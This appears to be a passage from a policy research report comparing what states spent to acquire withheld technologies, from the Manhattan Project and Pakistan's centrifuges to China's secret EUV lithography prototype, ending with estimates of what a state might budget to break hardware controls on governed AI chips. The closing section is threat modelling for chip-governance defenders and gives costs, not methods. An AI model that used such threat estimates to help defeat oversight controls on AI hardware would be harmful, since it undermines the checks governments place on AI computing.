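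Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026), and ASML buys almost all of them from other companies. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors. ASML's rivals dropped out early. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers set up a company to fund EUV research at US national laboratories. They later admitted ASML but kept out Canon and Nikon, because many Americans feared Japanese competition. In 2001 ASML bought the only other established equipment maker in the group. Nikon last mentioned its own EUV work in its 2013 annual report.

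The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China. ASML says it has never sold one to a Chinese customer.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had finished a prototype early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. After failing to match ASML's dimensions, the engineers had made the prototype many times larger to get more power. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

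The state runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. About 100 recent graduates reverse-engineer parts from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component earns a bonus. The project salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer.

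Most of this comes from people Reuters did not name, including two who knew the project and a few others who confirmed parts of the story. The Chinese government and Huawei did not answer questions. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) described the result as a light source, which is only one part of a lithography machine. But one of the unnamed sources said that an institute in Changchun had fed the light into the prototype's optical system.

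The origin of the EUV parts is hard to explain. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) reports that ASML says it has never shipped China an EUV machine or any component specially designed for one. Both accounts can be true if suppliers, former owners or middlemen sold the parts.

### Hiring former staff

The unnamed sources said reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without ASML's former engineers. Recruiters favoured Chinese-born staff who had recently retired, because they knew the technology and had less to lose professionally. One veteran received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands said Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

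People who work on controlled machines can still change jobs. ASML's staff sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy law limits how far the company can track them after they leave, and courts have little reach in China. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with government support.

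Recruitment was cheap compared with inventing the technology. Government documents from a hiring drive that began in 2019 offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. A hundred recruits at $700,000 each would cost $70 million, about 1 per cent of what ASML spent on EUV research. China could also hire people who had the kind of tacit production knowledge that Soviet atomic spies had mostly been unable to steal.

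Works in Progress argues that hiring ASML's engineers does not appear to have narrowed China's gap with ASML. That claim seems too strong if the Shenzhen prototype works as described, though it may be true of factory-ready machines. ASML lets only selected employees see its EUV secrets, and its engineers would not necessarily know how Zeiss polishes the mirrors.

### Developments in 2026

Officials and companies have confirmed the aim of the project but few of its details. Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines but gave no timetable (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the prototype as having produced no chips, and no later report of working chips had appeared by early December.

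Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source in October. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. If output rises in proportion to power, 15 watts would print seven or eight wafers an hour. ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025, according to its *Our business strategy*. Nobody has published the power of the Shenzhen prototype.

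Two South Korean professors interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suggested other motives for such announcements. One thought China wanted to persuade the United States that its export controls were pointless. The other said state-backed projects have to show results and can attract new money by publicising prototypes. Those motives apply less to the Shenzhen machine, which the government kept secret.

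American officials also suspect that China has obtained a complete machine. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised this with ASML's managers, and ASML denied it, according to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). All About Industries' *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China* cites company documents that list 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired, none of them in China. ASML can also detect automatically when a machine loses its connection. The list is good evidence against the theft of a working machine, but it would not show where every part of a retired machine had gone.

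Even a complete machine might not be enough to make a working copy. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers could learn about the components and some design choices from the machine, but could not gain the experience of making all the parts work together, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to keep it running.

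### What EUV cost ASML and its partners

ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. That averages about €350 million a year. Works in Progress reports that ASML's partners also spent heavily.

| Spending | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Over €6 billion in 17 years | The company's EUV research and development |
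| American research company | Over $270 million in six years | EUV research from 1997 |
| ASML's purchase of Cymer | $2.5 billion | A maker of light sources |
| Whole industry, to 2014 | Over $20 billion, by some estimates | EUV development by all companies |

These sums overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The price of Cymer covered its existing business as well as its EUV work. The industry estimate is the least certain figure, but it comes closest to the full programme cost, because suppliers and chipmakers had to develop mirrors, lasers and materials that ASML did not make. That estimate only covers spending up to five years before the first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale.

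### What the copy may have cost

Total spending on the Shenzhen project is not public. Apart from the signing bonuses, the few published figures come from the Changchun institute, which in 2025 offered lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries, grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000) and personal subsidies of 1 million yuan.

The table estimates the cost up to the prototype. It uses a duration of six years because Reuters described the machine as the result of a six-year government drive. The headcounts are two readings of "thousands of engineers". All the other inputs except the size of the bonuses are guesses.

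| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, on average | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Yearly cost of each, with overheads | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Staff cost over six years | $0.7 billion | $3 billion |
| Parts, instruments and buildings | $0.4 billion (half of staff cost) | $3 billion (equal to staff cost) |
| Signing bonuses | $0.04 billion (100 people) | $0.2 billion (300 people) |
| Total | About $1.1 billion | About $6.2 billion |

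The range could be too high if many of the engineers worked on older machines or joined late, or too low if the state paid for several competing approaches, as the Manhattan Project did. Asia Times (2025) cites Chinese media reports of two teams working in parallel on EUV light sources.

China's work on DUV machines, which are easier to build than EUV machines, gives a rough check on the low estimate of the EUV project's cost. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, leads production of the Chinese DUV machines. The company has registered capital of 7 billion yuan ($1 billion), though it may not have spent it all. If one company needs that much for the easier machine, the EUV project probably cost more than the low estimate.

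The high estimate is close to the €6 billion (roughly $7 billion) that ASML spent, but ASML's spending led to machines that factories could use, while China's has so far produced a prototype. Ten more years of spending at the same rate would bring China's total to between $3 billion and $17 billion, not counting the cost of building factories to produce the machines in quantity.

The machines cost about $250 million each, so the money spent so far would have bought between four and 25 of them from ASML. Much of it therefore counts as denial premium. But China would probably have paid for some of this research anyway because, according to one source, it wants the United States completely out of its supply chains.

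### What remained hard

The unnamed sources blamed the prototype's poor performance mainly on optics. Zeiss's mirrors take months to make and are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its imperfections would measure only millimetres. ASML had expected optics to be its biggest problem, but Zeiss solved it fairly early, and the light source caused the longest delays. The Shenzhen team has a working light source of some kind but no supplier like Zeiss.

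Even China's older type of machine, DUV, seems to depend on the German company Zeiss. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine contains Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

A machine that prints one good chip may still be useless to a factory. ASML shipped EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, but they were slow and often broke down. Years later, engineers from ASML and TSMC were still trying to reach 500 wafers a day for a month. They made the tin droplets about half as large so that less debris settled on the mirror that collects the light.

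Producing many machines is even harder. Aishengna planned to build about five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while James puts ASML's yearly output at 130. ASML expected to deliver about 65 EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026).

### Money, people or time

Forecasts of China's progress differ less than they seem to, because they refer to different achievements. The 2028 target is for making working chips with the prototype. In *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026), the head of Zeiss puts China about 15 years behind on EUV machines. The experts Jo consulted doubted that China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade.

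ASML's history shows how both kinds of forecast could be right. ASML delivered a prototype to an American research centre in 2006, and the centre used it to make the first full-size test chips in 2008, but phones with EUV-made chips went on sale only in 2019. At the same pace, a prototype finished in 2025 would make test chips in 2027 and lead to commercial products in 2038.

China could be faster, because some of ASML's delays came from doubt and lack of money. The US Energy Department nearly ended the early research in 1996 to save money. In 2012 ASML was struggling to pay for EUV and sold a 23 per cent stake to Intel, Samsung and TSMC. A state copying a machine that already works does not have to convince investors that the machine can be built. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China was not "starting from zero" and that only the timing was in doubt.

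Zeiss and ASML also have reasons to play down a future competitor. ASML's shares fell 8 per cent when news of the Chinese DUV machines broke in July 2026. But the project's own people reported the same problems that the two companies' managers describe.

Money does not seem to be the main limit. Even the high estimate comes to about $1 billion a year, while Chinese state support for chips has averaged $14 billion a year. The government was also able to hire engineers who knew ASML's machines, but people who can make the mirrors are scarcer. An institute that cannot recruit them has to train its own by making mirrors, measuring the faults and trying again. More money can pay for several teams to do this at once, but each attempt still takes months.

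## The cases on one scale

China's EUV project has probably cost between $0.2 billion and $1 billion a year, and its machine has yet to print a working chip. The Manhattan Project, which produced working bombs, cost about $7 billion a year at today's prices. The table lists all seven cases in 2026 dollars, with a dash where no usable figure exists.

| Case | Years | Programme cost | Cost per year | Share of GDP per year | Acquisition cost | Time to a working result | Lag behind the leader | Confidence in the cost |
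|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–45 | $28bn | $7bn | 0.4% at peak, 0.2% on average | None | 2.6 years | None | High |
| Soviet bomb | 1945–49 | — | — | 0.6–0.8% (construction only, early 1950s) | — | 4 years | 4 years | Fair for the share |
| Ryad mainframes | From 1967 | — | — | — | $0.6–1.1bn (forecast, equipment imports only) | About 4 years | 7 years, later growing | Low |
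| VPK collection | Around 1980 | — | $2.5–4.8bn (reserve) | About 0.1% | The whole reserve | — | 5–10 years in most fields | Fair for the reserve |
| Pakistan's centrifuges | 1976–84 | $1.5–3bn | $0.2–0.3bn | 0.2–0.4% | — | 8–11 years | 10–13 years behind India | Fair |
| China's chip support | 2014–23 | $180bn | $18bn | 0.1% | — | Older chips only | About two chip generations | Fair |
| China's EUV copy | 2019–25 | $1.1–6.2bn so far | $0.2–1bn | Under 0.01% | $0.04–0.2bn (signing bonuses only) | 6 years to a prototype | 15–19 years | Low |

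The row for China's chips covers all state support, because the Big Fund's registered capital is not spending. The range for the VPK comes from two exchange rates, $1.47 and $2.80 to the rouble. The VPK's share of GDP is based on an assumed Soviet output of about 600 billion roubles a year.

The sums use the GDP price index to adjust for inflation. Consumer prices have risen faster, with the consumer price index reproduced by US Inflation Calculator going from 17.6 in 1944 to 333.9 in July 2026. Using that index would raise the cost of the Manhattan Project to about $36 billion and Pakistan's range to between $1.8 billion and $3.6 billion, so the gap between the two programmes would hardly change.

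### Gaps and poor fits

None of the three Soviet cases has a programme total. Ryad's is left blank because converting Dorodnitsyn's forecast of 10 billion roubles at the official rate would give a misleading figure of more than $80 billion in 2026 dollars, about three times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

Three cases are hard to compare with the rest. The VPK collected thousands of unrelated items, so it was not working toward a single result. Ten years of its reserve would come to $25 billion to $48 billion, roughly as much as the Manhattan Project or more. That figure excludes the factories that used what the VPK collected. China's chip support is partly ordinary industrial policy, and the state owns shares that it can sell. The Manhattan Project had a single clear goal, but nobody was withholding the technology from the United States.

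Pakistan's centrifuges and China's EUV machine are the only cases that have both a specific technology that others withheld and an estimate of the total cost. The estimates for the two run from about $1 billion to $6 billion, and the EUV project is unfinished.

The table also suggests that a state can save money by taking longer. Pakistan took three to four times as long as the United States to get a bomb and spent 5 to 11 per cent as much. The extra time explains only part of the saving, since Pakistan also had foreign designs and help.

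### Dollars and shares of GDP

Rankings by cost and by burden can differ greatly. The next table compares the Manhattan Project with Pakistan's programme to enrich uranium at Kahuta and build a first weapon.

| | Manhattan Project | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2026 dollars | $28 billion | $1.5–3 billion |
| Cost in dollars of the time | $1.89 billion | $0.45–0.9 billion |
| GDP over the whole period | About $820 billion in 4 years | About $207 billion in 9 years |
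| Average share of GDP | 0.23% | 0.22–0.43% |
| Total cost as a share of one average year's GDP | 0.9% | 2–4% |
| Share of military spending | About 0.7% | 4–8% |

In dollars, the United States spent nine to 19 times as much as Pakistan. But Pakistan spent at least about the same share of its output each year, for more than twice as long, so its total burden relative to output was two to four times as large. The difference in military spending is larger still, partly because the United States was fighting a world war.

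China's chip support is the largest sum in the main table, at more than six times the cost of the Manhattan Project, but as a share of GDP it is about half the low estimate for Pakistan.

The same share of GDP also buys more as an economy grows. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Apollo programme cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, over four times as much as the Manhattan Project, yet each took 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year.

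### Secrets and production

The Soviet Union clearly spent far less on obtaining the bomb's secrets than on building the capacity to produce it, since the spies were few and mostly unpaid, while production took hundreds of thousands of workers. The same is probably true of Ryad, since foreign purchases were a small part of its cost, although nobody knows what the secret collection cost.

The United States had no foreign secrets to buy, but it too spent most of its money on production. Wellerstein points out that physicists in many countries knew the basic ideas behind chain reactions and uranium enrichment before 1945. The official American accounts left out the harder parts, such as the chemistry, the metallurgy and the design of the plants.

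Pakistan fits if its stolen designs are counted separately from its imported parts. The designs cost almost nothing, but the parts may have taken a large share of the budget. Production also took most of the time. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) quotes Khan as saying that his team first enriched uranium on 6 April 1978 and reached weapons grade by early 1983. By his dates, which may be optimistic, getting from first enrichment to weapons grade took nearly five years.

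The evidence from China is thinner. The first phase of the Big Fund paid mainly for chip factories, but there is no figure for what Chinese companies spent on foreign secrets. Signing bonuses make up 3 to 4 per cent of the estimated cost of the EUV prototype, though most of that estimate is guesswork and China has not yet had to pay for mass production.

The VPK may be an exception, since its reserve was larger than the research savings the ministries reported. But its figures can't be compared with production costs, because the ministries paid for the factories.

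### How heavy the burden was for poorer states

Pakistan is the best example of a poor state that accepted a heavy burden to spend a small sum, though the spending strained the country without causing a crisis. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2023) considers all estimates of Pakistan's nuclear spending highly uncertain, but thinks the spending is probably not a large share of the military budget. A former army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, said the whole programme cost $250 million, according to Dawn's *KRL audit report submitted to NCA*. Khan said it had cost less than the country's American F-16 fighters. Both men were defending a programme they had helped to run, so their agreement is weak evidence.

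These budgets also leave out the costs of damage to public health and the environment. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) cites an estimate of about $800 million a year for Pakistan's nuclear programme in 2011, or as much as $2 billion with those costs included, but says the larger figure is hard to verify.

The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States, but it still spent substantial sums on its bomb and accepted a heavier burden to do so, because its leaders thought the weapon essential to survival. They were unwilling to strain the economy for mainframe computers, and the VPK's entire reserve took only about 0.1 per cent of GDP.

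The other cases do not fit the pattern. The United States was the richest country in the world, and China's chip support is very large but a light burden. The EUV project is a negligible burden for China, even at its high cost estimate.

### Delay and prevention

Denial did not stop the Soviet Union or Pakistan from building a nuclear bomb. The Soviet bomb came four years after the American one, and export controls delayed Pakistan's by three years at most. Denial did keep Pakistan from getting a French plutonium plant, but Pakistan already had another route to a bomb. The VPK's collectors could likewise try again after a failure.

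It is harder to say whether denial delayed or prevented success in electronics. The Soviet bloc made working Ryad computers and China made working chips of older designs, but neither caught up with the leader. Being behind matters more for computers than for bombs, because an old bomb can still destroy a city, while an old computer loses most of its value once rivals have much faster ones. A delay of a few years may therefore achieve a great deal against a technology that improves quickly, even if it achieves little against a weapon.

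Weak industry caused part of the Soviet and Chinese lag, so not all of it can be attributed to export controls. The controls have kept China from buying EUV machines and may have delayed its own version, but it is too early to tell whether they have prevented one. The Manhattan Project doesn't test the effect of export controls, because it faced none.

### Iraq: large spending and no weapon

All seven cases are large programmes that determined governments kept going. Iraq's government was just as determined but never got a bomb. Davis and Kay, who both took part in the United Nations inspections after the Gulf War, valued the equipment and staff that Iraq used between 1981 and 1991 at $5 billion to $10 billion (*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, 1992). That is about $13 billion to $26 billion in 2026 dollars, or four to 17 times what Pakistan spent. If Iraq's economy produced around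 $50 billion a year, the programme took 1 to 2 per cent of GDP, a larger share than any in the main table, while Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the period.

The estimate of Iraq's spending is rough. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that an initial figure of about $5 billion later doubled. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, gives $5 billion to $10 billion for the enrichment work alone. It also counts about 7,000 staff in the main organisations at the peak, while Davis and Kay count 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Spread over 27,000 people and ten years, $5 billion comes to $18,500 per person a year, about five times what Khan could have spent per person at Kahuta. Iraq may have bought extravagantly, or the inspectors may have valued its equipment at Western prices.

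According to *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Iraq spent as much as $8 billion on calutrons, electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. The United States had built similar machines at Y-12 and abandoned them after World War II. American documents on the method had been public for decades, so Iraq did not need to steal it. Most of the cost was for building the plant.

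Iraq pursued other routes at the same time because its officials did not know which would work. *Iraq's shop-till-you-drop nuclear program* compares this approach to the Manhattan Project and describes networks of buyers in Europe, North America and Asia. But foreign equipment did not give Iraqi engineers the practical experience to take centrifuges from the laboratory into production.

Experts disagree about how close Iraq came to building a bomb. Davis and Kay thought it was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one, whereas *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* predicted serious trouble in moving from a pilot plant to large-scale production. The 1991 war ended the programme before either view could be tested. Allied bombing destroyed many key sites, and inspectors eliminated or converted nearly everything else, according to the Arms Control Association.

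Iraq spent billions over ten years without getting a weapon, but this does not show that export controls would have stopped the programme. Iraq belongs among the high cases for willingness to pay, because the government was still spending when the war began.

### Libya: equipment without a working plant

Libya tried to buy 20 calutrons from the French company Thomson-CSF in 1973, but the French government blocked the sale, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. In the 1990s Khan, who built Pakistan's enrichment plant, ignored export controls and agreed to supply Libya with centrifuges, designs and training through a private network.

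American officials said in March 2004 that Libya had paid the network at least $100 million (about $180 million in 2026 dollars), according to Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the purchases took place over ten years and included warhead designs.

NTI reports two other figures. Saif Qadhafi, the son of Libya's leader, put the cost at roughly $40 million, while Western officials thought Libya had paid Pakistani scientists up to $100 million for technical help. The payments to the scientists may overlap with those to the network, so adding the two sums could count some money twice.

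Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million components, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. Even if $100 million had paid for nothing else, that would be only $10,000 per centrifuge. Libya was still far from a bomb when it gave up its programme in December 2003, and the network had not delivered the full order. The next month, the United States flew out 55,000 pounds (about 25 tonnes) of equipment, according to Fox News' *Energy Dept. Displays Libyan Nuke Equipment*.

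Almost all of Libya's recorded spending went on acquisition, because the country never got as far as running a plant. The $100 million therefore greatly understates what a bomb would cost. Pakistan spent eight to 17 times as much in real terms, and it had Khan's own team to assemble and repair the machines. Libya's modest spending also does not show that a larger budget would have failed.

### South Korea and Taiwan: stopping under American pressure

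South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, began work on nuclear weapons because he feared that the United States would withdraw its troops (Han 2020, *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*). He set up research institutes and tried to import a French plant for extracting plutonium. He reportedly told his scientists to build bombs by 1977 (Wilson Center, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*). American intelligence on the work reached the Ford administration in autumn 1974 (Burr 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*).

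South Korea was in the final stages of buying the plant when the United States intervened, according to Time's *Radioactive Slips*. Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the whole weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report cited in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. The report also found that some activity continued. The next government closed the institutes in 1982. None of these accounts gives a total cost.

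Taiwan's defence ministry proposed a $140 million plan in 1967, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*. That is about $1.1 billion in 2026 dollars. Spread over five years, the money would have taken around 0.8 per cent of GDP a year, twice the American peak. President Chiang Kai-shek dropped the plan after his science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, argued against it. Some in the military later called Wu a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*.

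Taiwan continued related research. The United States secretly confronted its government in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Taiwan resisted, although it depended on the United States as an ally, and Washington was left unsure whether it had stopped, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. In January 1988 the United States smuggled out its informant in the programme, the scientist Chang Hsien-yi. Taiwan then stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). It also shut down a reactor and surrendered its heavy water.

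Dependence on an ally, rather than the price of a programme, explains why South Korea and Taiwan stopped while Pakistan went on. Taiwan rejected a plan costing $1.1 billion in today's money, and Pakistan approved one costing $1.5 billion. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for protection, and they could lose far more than the cost of a reactor by defying it. Pakistan risked mainly its American aid, and its leaders did not trust any foreign guarantee against India. The threat of losing an ally therefore strongly deters only a state that depends on that ally.

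### What the choice of cases does to the estimate

Of the four extra cases, Iraq and Libya widen the estimated range of what a state may spend without success. South Korea and Taiwan lower the estimated chance that a state will carry a programme through, but they provide little evidence of what it would spend if it did.

Suppose five states consider a programme. Three commit and spend $3 billion each, while two stop after spending $100 million each. The average is $1.84 billion, which none of them spent. A defender estimating how often states pursue such programmes needs to count all five, but one who already faces a committed state should plan for $3 billion.

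Three of the seven nuclear programmes covered here produced a bomb. The seven are not a random sample, so this is not a general success rate. Adding more programmes that ended after a feasibility study would lower the average spending, but a defender would learn little from them about the most determined states.

The claim that denial delays more than it prevents depends most on the choice of cases, because a list of states that obtained a technology will always make denial look like a mere delay. Pressure on both the buyer and the seller kept South Korea from getting the French plant, so prevention is possible. The claim that secrets cost less than production depends much less on the choice of cases, because Iraq spent billions on a process that anyone could read about.

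## From past spending to a budget for breaking governed AI chips

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates that a state would commit about 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion, to one top-priority operation. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
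|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| 2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
| 3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Criminal group, or an insider with fewer resources |
| 4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

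The budgets cover only the operation, not the infrastructure and access that a state in the top class has built up over decades. If "years" means four years, the top class spends $250,000 per person per year, compared with $100,000 in the class below.

### What the billion-dollar figure measures

RAND drew up the classes to help AI companies protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who steals the weights once can copy them for almost nothing. An attacker of governed chips may have to repeat part of the work on every chip, so the same $1 billion could achieve much less. But the chip attacker may have the chips in its own laboratory, while a weight thief has to get into someone else's systems unnoticed.

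The figure is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six from national security agencies and 14 from leading AI companies. It describes the classes as rough thresholds on a continuum. The experts agreed less about what the two highest classes can do than about what the other three can do.

Public figures on cyber spending suggest that a budget of $1 billion is plausible for a rich state. RAND reports that the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, so an operation costing $250 million a year would have taken about 7 per cent of that. It would have taken about 31 to 63 per cent of North Korea's alleged cyber spending of $400 million to $800 million.

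RAND also warns against estimating the cost of an attack as if the state were starting from nothing. States reuse their tools, so one more attack costs much less than developing the capability did. A state that already runs advanced semiconductor laboratories would have paid for much of its equipment before it began attacking governed chips.

RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the classes unchanged to the research know-how behind AI models. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, thinks a project needs protection against the top class only if it is so strategic that keeping out a state's highest-priority operations is critical.

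Chip-control researchers have not settled on RAND's figure. Petrie's $1 billion attacker is a group outside government, and he gives no budget for a state. If a private group could raise that much, a state's budget should be higher. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a state attacking openly might deploy thousands of experts, which is also more than RAND allows. Ansari ranks attackers by capability rather than spending.

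The historical figures lie on both sides of RAND's.

| Spending | 2026 dollars |
|---|---|
| VPK reserve for an average requirement | $0.7–1.4 million |
| VPK limit for a chip tester, the highest published | $22–43 million |
| RAND's top class | Up to $1 billion |
| China's EUV copy, so far | $1.1–6.2 billion |
| Pakistan's first weapon | $1.5–3 billion |
| Manhattan Project | $28 billion |

RAND's limit is 23 to 45 times what Soviet officials would pay for the chip tester, but it is below every estimate for a whole programme. How much a state would spend on breaking governed chips therefore depends partly on whether an attack is more like buying one piece of equipment or running a whole programme.

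### A factory or a single purchase

The largest historical sums mostly paid for factories. A state that already holds governed chips doesn't need to build a factory and only has to make the chips usable. An attack might therefore resemble a single VPK requirement, and a budget of $1 billion would then be far too high.

But the VPK's limit left out the work of studying and copying the item, which could cost far more. East Germany's copy of an IBM mainframe took at least 7,000 man-years, or 1,000 people for seven years. At $100,000 per person per year, that labour would cost $700 million. China's EUV prototype, also based partly on samples, has probably cost even more.

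Working on each chip could also become an industrial task. At $10,000 of labour and machine time per chip, 100,000 chips would cost $1 billion, on top of the cost of finding a method. The VPK comparison therefore works well for a control that a single discovery can defeat cheaply on every chip, but poorly for one that forces the attacker to treat chips individually, because the budget then has to cover something closer to a production line.

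### National totals and single operations

China's chip support, about $180 billion over ten years, went to an entire industry, so it should not be read as the budget for one attack, just as the VPK's annual reserve was not the price of one chip tester. The average cyber operation seems fairly cheap. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Dividing the Defense Department's 2020 allocation by that number gives $16 million per operation, although the two figures come from different years and agencies.

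However, an average is a bad guide to what a government would spend on a priority target, and a national total shows how much money it could redirect. Five per cent of one year's Chinese chip support is $900 million, nearly as much as RAND's top attacker budget. The subsidies are meant to give China chips that foreign governments cannot withhold, and unlocking foreign chips would serve part of the same purpose. A government could also raise the budget after a failure, as the VPK could.

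National totals show that China could afford a $1 billion attack. Whether it would choose to mount one depends on what the unlocked chips are worth, which the totals do not measure.

### Skills and time

The attacker may be limited by a shortage of experts rather than of money. RAND's top attacker class consists of people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, and a government cannot train a thousand of them quickly. China's lithography project has had the same difficulty finding people who can make mirrors.

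Delay matters especially for AI chips because they become outdated quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor is launched. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates that the computing capacity the industry adds worldwide is doubling every nine months. At that rate, the capacity added each quarter grows sixteenfold in three years, so a batch of chips equal to 16 per cent of a quarter's new capacity today would equal only 1 per cent by the time a three-year attack succeeded.

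Secrecy can also limit how many people work on an attack. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company evading domestic rules would trust only a few employees, and note that Volkswagen's emissions fraud involved dozens. States can keep much larger groups quiet, at least for a time. Pakistan and Iraq each employed thousands on their nuclear programmes.

A state can use money to relieve some of these shortages. It can try several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did, or hire people who know the technology, as China did when it recruited from ASML. A method that works on one chip might also work on later chips with the same protection. Still, a larger budget does not shorten an attack in proportion, so a designer should ask how long a protection would take to break as well as how much it would cost.

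### Other sources of computing power

A state that wants computing power will not rationally pay more to unlock chips than it would pay to get the same power elsewhere. It could smuggle chips that have no controls, rent computers abroad, buy whatever chips are legal or make its own. The cheapest adequate alternative limits the attacker's budget, however much the state values computing power.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

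Other evidence supports the scale but not a precise number.

- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips.
- CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.
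- Researchers who searched three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

At $30,000 each, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be worth about $20 billion. This is more direct evidence of demand for the chips than any of the historical programmes, but much of the money probably came from companies, and most of it would have gone on the ordinary price of the hardware.

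Smuggled chips became much more expensive during 2026. Nvidia's B300 server cost 4 million yuan (about $560,000) on the Chinese black market around the end of 2025, and its price had more than doubled by June, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million in late November, five to six times the US price. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers had also tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze.

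A B300 server holds eight chips, so the top asking price is $425,000 per chip. If each B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, that is $170,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $28,000 at the end of 2025. Actual sale prices may be lower, but the cost of this alternative still seems to have risen several times over in less than a year.

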